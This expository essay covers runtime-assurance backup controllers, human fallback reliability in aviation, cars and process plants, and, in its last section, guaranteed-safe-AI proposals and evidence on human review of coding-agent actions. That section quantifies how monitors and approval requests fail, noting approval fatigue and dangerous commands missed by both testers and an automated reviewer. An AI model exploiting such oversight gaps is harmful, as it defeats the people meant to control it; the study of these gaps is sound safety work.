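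No such quick check can show whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system can safely carry out the command, even if it is a poor one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions in which the secondary one could stabilize it.

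*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup controller needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety. It does not have to finish the trip. A delivery drone's backup, for example, might do nothing except land the drone.

### When to switch

The switching rule depends on the difference between a state that is allowed and one the system can recover from. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no safety limit, but no controller can stop it in time.

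Let $R$ be the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Let $\tau$ be the longest delay between a change in the system's state and the moment the backup takes effect. Finally, let $\text{Reach}_\tau(x)$ be all the states the system could get to from its present state $x$ during that delay, whatever the advanced controller commands. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while

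$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R$$

When this stops being true, the system switches to the backup. The rule ensures that the system is still in $R$ when the backup takes effect, and the backup keeps it safe from there. The proof assumes nothing about how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common shortcut is to shrink $R$ by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks.

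For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, with a backup that brakes at $a$, the system must switch at a distance of at least

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a 0.5-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 10 meters before the brakes act and 40 meters while stopping, so the system has to switch at least 50 meters before the obstacle. The table shows how this distance changes with the assumptions.

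| Case, starting at 20 m/s | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, steady speed | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Dry road, accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay | 10 m | 46 m | 57 m |
| Wet road (braking at 2.5 m/s²), steady speed | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |
| Dry road, a person who brakes after 10 s | 200 m | 40 m | 240 m |

The second row shows why the rule has to allow for the worst command the advanced controller could give during the delay. The last row uses the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives drivers to respond. It shows that the backup's main advantage over a person is its much shorter delay.

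A rule computed for a dry road fails on a wet one. The system switches at 50 meters, the brakes act at 40, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The monitor and the backup have both worked as designed, but the proof holds only for a dry road. A Simplex guarantee is therefore conditional, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

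The designers could assume a wet road at all times, but the car would then drive slower than necessary on dry roads. If it can see 50 meters ahead, it could drive at 20 m/s under the dry-road rule but at only 14.6 m/s under the wet-road one. Even the wet-road rule would fail on ice. The car could instead estimate the road's grip as it drives, but the guarantee would then depend on that estimate.

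### Finding the recoverable set

$R$ has a simple formula for a car braking in a straight line, but not for most systems. Engineers can try to compute it in advance, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, this becomes very difficult for systems with many variables, and the result may be much smaller than the true set, so the backup takes over unnecessarily. They can instead simulate the backup's maneuver repeatedly while the system runs and switch when the simulated maneuver only just succeeds. This requires much less advance work, but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of $R$ as the constraint on safe switching.

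Checks at run time can also replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 fighters, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. In these designs, the backup keeps proposing plans, and the system stores the latest one that passed the check. If the next proposal fails, the system follows the stored plan. The check still relies on a model of how the aircraft moves.

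The switching rule must also cover when control returns to the advanced controller. If it returns as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the machinery. Many designs therefore keep the backup controller active until the system meets a separate condition for switching back.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot is the advanced controller. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now. If that path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system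 rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Pull-up warnings sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor called "two recover" three times over the radio. The unconscious pilot couldn't respond, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

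The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them unprotected. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up could still avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the designers do not count later activations as a nuisance. In a dive like the student's, an aircraft descends at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. A warning to a person would have to come much earlier, and some of those warnings would annoy pilots who were flying low on purpose.

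Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, parts of which date from about 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system and may be biased in its favor, but an aircraft pulling itself out of a dive is fairly strong evidence that it works. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 deaths. Confirming that figure would also require a count of the crashes the system should have prevented but did not.

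Auto GCAS has an operating envelope too. It does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack, or when a system it depends on has failed. In those conditions, the pilot has no automatic protection against hitting the ground.

### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland replaces the pilot of a small aircraft for the rest of the flight. Someone on board can activate it, or it can turn itself on if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, informs air traffic control and lands. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), and it had landed one of them in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

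On December 20, 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Autoland activated by itself and landed the aircraft near Denver without injuries, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. Autoland's automatic radio message included a report that the crew were incapacitated, which the operator later said was untrue, according to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned, the operator said in a statement quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

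Autoland cannot directly observe whether a pilot is fit to fly, so it relies on signs such as a loss of cabin pressure. The pilots on this flight were fit to fly despite that sign, but switching early was still reasonable because a lack of oxygen can impair pilots before they notice it. The landing shows that Autoland can complete the whole task in a real emergency. It is little evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding in this single attempt. Autoland also has not yet had to land in a real emergency with nobody on board able to fly.

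### Causes that disable both controllers

A backup is much less useful if the fault that stops the main controller also stops the backup. Let $p$ be the chance per hour that the main controller fails, $c$ the share of those failures whose cause also disables the backup, and $q$ the chance that the backup fails for some other reason when needed. The chance per hour of losing both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,q\,]$$

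If $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in 1,000 and the two controllers share no causes of failure, they fail together once in a million hours. If just 5 percent of the main controller's failures also disable the backup, they fail together about once in 20,000 hours. Making the backup ten times less likely to fail for other reasons would hardly change that figure.

A backup controller often fails along with the main one because they share a sensor. On Air France 447, ice left the autopilot without reliable airspeed readings. A backup that needed those readings would also have failed, even with perfect software, but one that only held the aircraft's pitch and thrust could have worked without them.

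Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. A position error could therefore mislead both the system and a pilot navigating by the same GPS. Hobbs and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a failed navigation unit makes the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS tests the data it receives and does not act if a supporting system has failed.

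Shared software can also cause both controllers to fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching software run in every control cycle. If both controllers use the same operating system, a crash can stop the backup when the system needs it. Sha suggests building the backup into a programmable chip so that it doesn't need an operating system.

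Both controllers usually act through the same brakes, engines or control surfaces. Worn brakes, like a wet road, shrink the recoverable set without changing the switching rule.

### When a backup is better than a person

A backup controller needs a safe action that is simple enough to verify. A car can usually stop, and a fighter heading for the ground can pull up. An airliner in cruise has no equally simple option, because it has to keep flying until it can land. Autoland therefore needs far more software than a braking controller, which makes it harder to verify.

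| Situation | Better fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a few seconds away and a simple maneuver prevents it | Backup controller | It can act within a fraction of a second |
| The person may be asleep, unconscious or out of practice | Backup controller | It does not depend on the person's condition |
| A fault has disabled the backup's sensors | Person, if they can see or measure what the sensors cannot | They do not share the cause of the failure |
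| The designers did not foresee the situation | Person, if there is time to think | The backup's proof does not cover it |
| The safe action depends on something the sensors cannot detect | Person, if they can find it out | A standard maneuver may make things worse |

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian belongs in the last row. All of a person's advantages depend on having time and usable information. If an unforeseen failure leaves only two seconds, neither a person nor a simpler controller is a reliable fallback, and the designers have to make the failure less likely or keep the system out of situations where it could happen.

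Adding a backup also adds parts that can fail and software to test. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could meet the design requirements by itself. In that case, engineers can leave out the advanced controller and the switch between the two.

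## How much safety a human fallback can be credited with

Engineers who rely on a person as the fallback have to estimate how often that person will fail. Let $r$ be the number of times per hour that the system leaves its operating envelope, $m$ the share of those exits that the system does not detect, and $h$ the share of detected exits in which the person fails to prevent harm. If every exit that nobody recovers from causes harm, the rate of harm is

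$$H = r\,[\,m + (1-m)\,h\,]$$

Suppose a system leaves its envelope once in 10,000 hours, misses 5 percent of those exits, and has an operator who fails in 10 percent of the rest. The result is 1.45 harms per 100,000 hours, compared with 10 if there were no fallback. The table shows how this rate changes when either the system's detection or the operator's response improves.

| Missed exits | Human failures | Harms per 100,000 hours | Reduction in risk |
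|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.45 | 7 times |
| 5% | 1% | 0.60 | 17 times |
| 5% | None | 0.50 | 20 times |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 | 9 times |
| 1% | 1% | 0.20 | 50 times |

Making the operator ten times more reliable cuts the harm by a factor of only 2.4, because missed exits still cause 0.5 harms. After that, even a perfect operator would reduce the harm only slightly, so the designers have to improve detection.

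The formula is too pessimistic for a system whose supervisor sometimes notices an exit that the software missed. It can also be too optimistic, because improving one number may make another worse. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 1998 industry study of engine malfunctions. Engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but the rate of accidents per departure in which the crew responded wrongly to an engine malfunction had stayed about the same. Crews were therefore probably mishandling a larger share of malfunctions. One possible reason is that fewer pilots had started out as flight engineers and become experts on engine trouble.

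### When two layers fail together

Two layers of protection can fail together even if they share no parts, because the same conditions may be hard for both. Suppose each layer fails 10 percent of the time, but only in the same hard fifth of cases, such as those in thick fog. Each must then fail in half of the hard cases. Even if the failures are independent within the hard cases, the chance that both fail is

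$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give only 1 percent. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the actual combined rate to 2.5 percent, whereas multiplying all three rates would give 0.1 percent.

The same problem affects $h$ in the first formula. An operator's average record is the right number to use only if exits happen in average conditions. If exits happen only in the hard fifth of cases, an operator who fails 10 percent of the time overall will fail in half of the exits, which raises the harm rate from 1.45 to 5.25 per 100,000 hours.

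### The credit that process plants allow

Chemical plants have explicit rules for how much safety a human fallback can be credited with. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something happens that could cause an accident, then multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of those safeguards.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It accepts that 1 in 100 may be achievable, but nothing better, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of all three. A plant that claims better than 1 in 10 has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system, with a formal reliability target. Under the guidance HSE cites, the operator's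 response to such an alarm should be written down, simple, obvious and always the same, and the alarm must stay on view for as long as it is active.

According to HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), the international process industry standard IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction credited to a plant's basic control system, including its operators' actions, to a factor of less than 10. HSL adds that the standard gives little or no guidance on including human factors in the analysis.

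The operator also has to qualify. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists four conditions:

- The person who responds is not the person who caused the problem.
- The response fits within the time before the process becomes dangerous.
- The alarm is clear, the steps are in writing, and the operator has been trained in them.
- There is evidence that the operator can reliably notice the alarm and act in time.

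The Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, notes that some companies give people no safety credit, partly because human error rates at a particular site are so hard to measure.

The reliability of the alarm equipment limits how much safety a human fallback can be credited with. In example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the sensor, logic, display and final device together failed 4.5 percent of the time with ordinary equipment and 2.4 percent with safety-rated equipment. Even a perfect operator could not bring the total failure rate down to 1 percent with either. If an operator using the ordinary equipment fails 1 time in 10, the total failure rate is about 14 percent, so the fallback can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of about 7 rather than 10.

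Few of the handovers in cars and aircraft would meet these conditions. The crew of Air France 447 received several alarms and messages at once, none of which identified the airspeed fault. A driver using Level 2 automation may get no alarm.

### Controllability classes in cars

Carmakers instead follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. Engineers rate each possible malfunction for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter) and controllability. Together, these ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, the strictest, and sets how strictly the carmaker must develop and test the part.

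| Controllability class | Drivers who can usually avoid harm | Level for the most severe and common hazards |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% or more | ASIL C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

Another class, C0, covers malfunctions that drivers can control in general. The boundaries at 90 and 99 percent correspond to failure rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the same figures HSE uses for plant operators. A plant counts its operator as a reduction in risk, whereas a carmaker may develop a part to a less strict level if drivers can control its malfunction. If the carmaker overestimates its drivers, the part is more likely to fail and the driver is less likely to cope.

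The evidence for a controllability rating can be thin. Protean Electric's *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) says that ISO 26262 gives examples of controllable situations but is less clear about how to build the evidence for a rating. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* says that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's guidance. One way to gather evidence is a customer clinic, in which ordinary people try out a system. The code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, covers both clinics and controllability.

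A driverless car gets no credit for a human fallback. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* explains that controllability refers to a human driver, so a car without one is always in controllability class C3.

### Predicting human error with THERP and HEART

Engineers without direct measurements can estimate a person's failure rate with a human reliability method. According to Risktec (2022), Swain and Guttmann developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. An analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. Risktec says the method stands up to audit but takes a lot of time and resources.

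THERP also allows for dependence between errors. If each error alone has probability $p$ and the second is highly dependent on the first, the chance of the second after the first is $(1+p)/2$. With $p$ at 10 percent, both errors happen in 5.5 percent of cases, close to the 5 percent in the example of the hard fifth. The analyst still has to judge how dependent the errors are, on a five-level scale from zero to complete.

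The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams first outlined in 1985, is quicker. The analyst picks a general type of task with a base error rate $p_0$, then adjusts for each condition that makes errors more likely:

$$P(\text{error}) = p_0 \prod_i \left[(k_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

Here $k_i$ is the most that condition $i$ can multiply the error rate, and $a_i$ is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. Suppose the base rate is 0.003, a shortage of time can multiply it by 11, and unfamiliarity can multiply it by 17. An analyst who sets the two judgments at 0.2 and 0.25 gets an error rate of 4.5 percent and would credit the operator with reducing the risk by a factor of 22. An analyst who sets both at 0.5 gets an error rate of 16 percent and a factor of 6.

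HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* warns that methods such as HEART must be applied by experts and are subject to user error. In a separate review, HSE found 72 potential human reliability tools, excluded 37 from further study, and noted that people might use such methods out of context.

Researchers have tested some methods against real operators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, analysts predicted how crews would perform in a nuclear plant simulator, and researchers compared the predictions with the crews' actual performance. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) published the results of the study's second phase. In a later US study, several teams applied each method so that researchers could separate the method's effect from the analyst's. The study found that analysts applied parts of the methods differently, which could change their results.

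These tests can show whether a method picks out the harder tasks. They are much less able to confirm a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because no simulator study has enough crews to observe such rare failures. A THERP or HEART estimate is therefore reasonable for comparing two designs, but on its own it is weak support for a large credit.

### What accident files leave out

The evidence in this calculation has so far mostly counted against people. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that it comes from a biased sample. They report that human error plays a part in up to 80 percent of accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify reducing or removing the pilot's role. But investigators study accidents closely and seldom collect data on flights in which a pilot fixed a problem.

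Suppose pilots face 1,000 dangerous malfunctions and recover from 990, and investigators find human error in each of the ten accidents that result. The investigators could truthfully report that human error contributed to 100 percent of the accidents, even though the pilots recovered from 99 percent of the malfunctions.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the missing data in aviation safety records to a problem from the Second World War. Allied planners mapped the bullet holes in returning bombers and at first wanted to put armor where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Aviation records have the reverse gap. They describe failures but leave out successes, which pilots and air traffic controllers rarely report because they regard adapting to routine problems as part of the job.

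In 2013, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry tried to fill the gap with observations from 9,155 normal flights. Trained observers had recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 percent of the flights, and only 10 percent went exactly as the crew had planned and programmed them. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this.

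The group also compared 26 accidents with 20 major incidents, serious events that stopped short of an accident. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the incidents but a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents. This suggests that crews often contain serious malfunctions, though the samples are small and cover only events related to controlling the flight path. Crews also made manual handling errors in more than 60 percent of the accidents.

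*The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, counts about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident between 2007 and 2016. Applying the 20 percent figure gives about 126,000 flights with a malfunction. ALPA divides that by 80 percent, the share of accidents that involve human error, and concludes that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed.

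This ratio can't be converted into a value for $h$, because most malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the crew had done nothing. If one in 1,000 malfunctions would have caused an accident, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one they contributed to. If the figure is one in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two. People also create some of the problems they later fix, so a full account would have to subtract those.

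### Two crews that recovered

Individual cases show what a person can add when no procedure fits. On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. The crew had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The FAA working group quotes the NTSB's conclusion that landing on the river gave a better chance of survival than trying to reach an airport.

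The captain's choice depended on judging how far the aircraft could glide and what lay below it, which no simple backup controller could have done. The automation also helped, because the aircraft's stall protection still worked. This was not a handover from automation in the usual sense, since the engines had failed while the flight controls still worked.

In a 2005 incident near Perth, Australia, a software fault let a Boeing 777's flight computer and autopilot use data from an accelerometer that the aircraft had already identified as faulty. The crew had no checklist for what followed, and an FAA working group lists the case among those in which pilots relied on their own knowledge and skill.

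Such cases show that people can rescue a system in an event its designers did not prepare it for, but not how often they do. Chandra and colleagues reviewed US Airways 1549 and two Qantas flights, whose crews all landed safely, along with Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, whose crews lost control. The FAA had picked all five as useful examples, so the three safe landings can't be used to estimate a success rate. The researchers mainly observed that experienced crews made sound, well-timed decisions and that time pressure may worsen a crew's response. They also cite a study of 107 voluntary reports of emergencies and abnormal events, only about a quarter of which described situations that the crew handled well.

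### What evidence would justify a credit

The most direct evidence would come from trials in which people face a real or simulated exit and either prevent the harm or do not. The calculation used for the 13 airspeed incidents before Air France 447 also gives the number of trials needed. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ after $n$ independent trials without a failure, $(1-p)^n$ must be no more than 5 percent, so

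$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more (C2, or a typical plant operator) | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more (C1, or the best plant operator) | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A clinic in which all 20 drivers succeed does not meet even the first row of the table, because the true failure rate could still be 14 percent.

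A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If drivers' true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the rate the test has to rule out, they have only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Drivers are likely to pass only if they fail much less often than the claim allows, so a company should expect to need more than 300 trials.

The trials must be independent. Thirty drivers who each take over ten times don't amount to 300 independent trials, because a driver who can't handle the situation may fail every time. In the worst case, their perfect record counts as only 30 trials and rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent. The takeover experiments also found that drivers respond faster the second time. The safest design is therefore to test each driver once.

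The participants must not know what is coming. In a 2005 experiment that Chandra and colleagues describe, a researcher named Au told 16 airline pilots that he was designing new alerts, to keep them from studying their emergency procedures beforehand. The pilots had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedure, even though they were under little stress and sitting in front of a poster of a cockpit.

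Trials also have to include the time it takes to notice the problem. FAA flight-test guidance accepts a three-second delay between a pilot recognizing an autopilot malfunction and taking corrective action in climb, cruise or descent. Chandra and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which the trim, which holds the nose at a steady angle, ran away in a light aircraft. The 25 pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to respond, and all but one took more than three. They took another 35 seconds, on average, to pull the circuit breaker that fixed the fault. The result shows how much time an estimate leaves out if it starts at recognition, but it does not disprove the three-second assumption for airline crews, because these were private-aircraft pilots and their times include noticing the fault.

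Finally, the participants and conditions have to match those of real exits. A carmaker that wants credit for its customers as a fallback should test customers, not employees, after a long uneventful drive and in the fog, darkness or roadworks that take the system outside its operating envelope. It should count anyone who never responds as a failure. The track experiment by Victor and others, in which 21 of 76 supervising drivers hit an obstacle, came closer to this than most. Its failure rate of 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 19 to 39 percent) is too high for even the C2 class in that situation.

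Records from cars in use could supply far more trials than any laboratory, but most would be easy. Three thousand safe takeovers at the ends of freeways would justify a large credit for that kind of handover, but very little for one in which a fallen load blocks the lane.

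## Human fallback behind guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want AI developers to prove that their systems are safe, much as engineers do for a backup controller. Such a proof would also hold only under certain conditions, so something has to take over when those conditions aren't met. That could be a person who reviews what the AI does, but the early evidence on how well people do this is poor.

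### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, according to the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

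One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. Its world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease.

The result is a conditional guarantee. If $W$ stands for "the world model is accurate", the verifier shows that

$$P(\text{violation} \mid W) \le p$$

and sets no limit for the case in which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for that case. If the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, that is 99 percent for 100 steps, 90 percent for 1,000 and 37 percent for 10,000. The estimate is cautious, since an error in the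 model does not always lead to harm. But someone has to supply $\varepsilon$, and the proof cannot.

### What takes over when the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if any appear. Because disabling it could itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car, they also call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example of an automated car, the main system meets a full specification in the conditions its designers modeled. Outside those conditions, the backup maintains a smaller core of safety rules, using a world model that makes weaker assumptions.

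They also suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. In the example, a limit of 100 steps would keep the chance of a model error to 1 percent per period. The risk would still add up over many periods unless the developers used what they learned to correct the model.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs a program called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. In the original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), people would do most of their work before deployment. Experts would audit the world models and specifications, and groups of stakeholders would decide whether each deployment should go ahead. One option for the running system was a backup controller in the black-box Simplex design.

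ARIA revised the plan in May 2026. The new version, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on such safeguards had become less likely. The program moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools. It still aims to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. ARIA also hopes to let a small human team "reliably steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

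Both plans use a machine for the fallback that has to act fast, which fits the evidence on how long people need to take over. But no fallback helps if the monitor misses an exit, as the harm-rate formula shows. A monitor can check the world model only against its own measurements, so it will miss an error that affects none of them, as happened with the Royal Majesty's drift.

### Objections to the guarantee

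Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said one proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes others who object that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world.

Ammann agrees, but replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and the safety proof may need nothing more. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything the real system could do and some things it couldn't. If the real system departs from the model anyway, a monitor should detect this and switch to a more conservative policy.

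Requiring a proof to hold for every possibility in a set works better for temperatures than for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a person as a set of possible behaviors and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, which an advanced AI might be able to exploit. A narrow set could leave out a reaction that leads to harm. If the set included every possible reaction, it would include responding to good advice by doing something harmful, so hardly any system that talks to people could meet the requirement.

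Another commenter on the post called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the proof behind a conditional one covers only what happens if the assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. Replying to a different critic, Martinez Suñe says that the approach does not rely on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero.

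### Supervising an agent compared with flying or driving

People already supervise AI agents without any such proof. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Some agents ask a person to approve each risky step, while others work until they finish or get stuck.

| | Pilot or driver | Person supervising an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
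| Time available | Often seconds | As long as the agent can wait, if it asks before acting |
| Number of requests | Usually few | Sometimes dozens or hundreds a day |
| What the person has to understand | The vehicle and its surroundings | Possibly hours of work that nobody watched |
| Could the person do the task? | Usually, though perhaps out of practice | Sometimes not, or only much more slowly |
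| Is stopping safe? | Often in a car, but not in an aircraft in flight | Usually for a draft, but not always for a half-finished change to a live system |

Experiments on takeover time are of little use for predicting how an agent's supervisor will perform, because the agent can usually wait for a response. Manual skill hardly matters either. The research on attention should carry over better, since it concerns how people treat a machine that is nearly always right. The finding that pilots lose track of a task the automation does for them should carry over too. The colonoscopy study may be a closer match than the pilot studies, because its doctors also used software to help them judge what they saw, though it is unclear why they did worse without it.

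An approval request most resembles an alarm in a chemical plant. A plant can count on its operator only if the alarm is clear and the response is simple and rehearsed. A request to approve an unfamiliar command, perhaps the hundredth that day, may meet neither condition.

### How well people review an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer might have approved as many, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so they may think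 harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

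The published totals also show how often the testers caught what the automated reviewer missed:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone let 116 dangerous commands through. If the testers had also checked the commands that auto mode allowed, and made the same choices as in the test, 110 would still have gone through. Adding the human layer would have reduced the risk by a factor of only 1.05, whereas a plant may claim a factor of 10 for a good operator. The testers caught 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both.

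The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and people who saw only a few doubtful commands might look at them more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge each action, which the testers did badly, but may at least realize from the run of blocked actions that something is wrong. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

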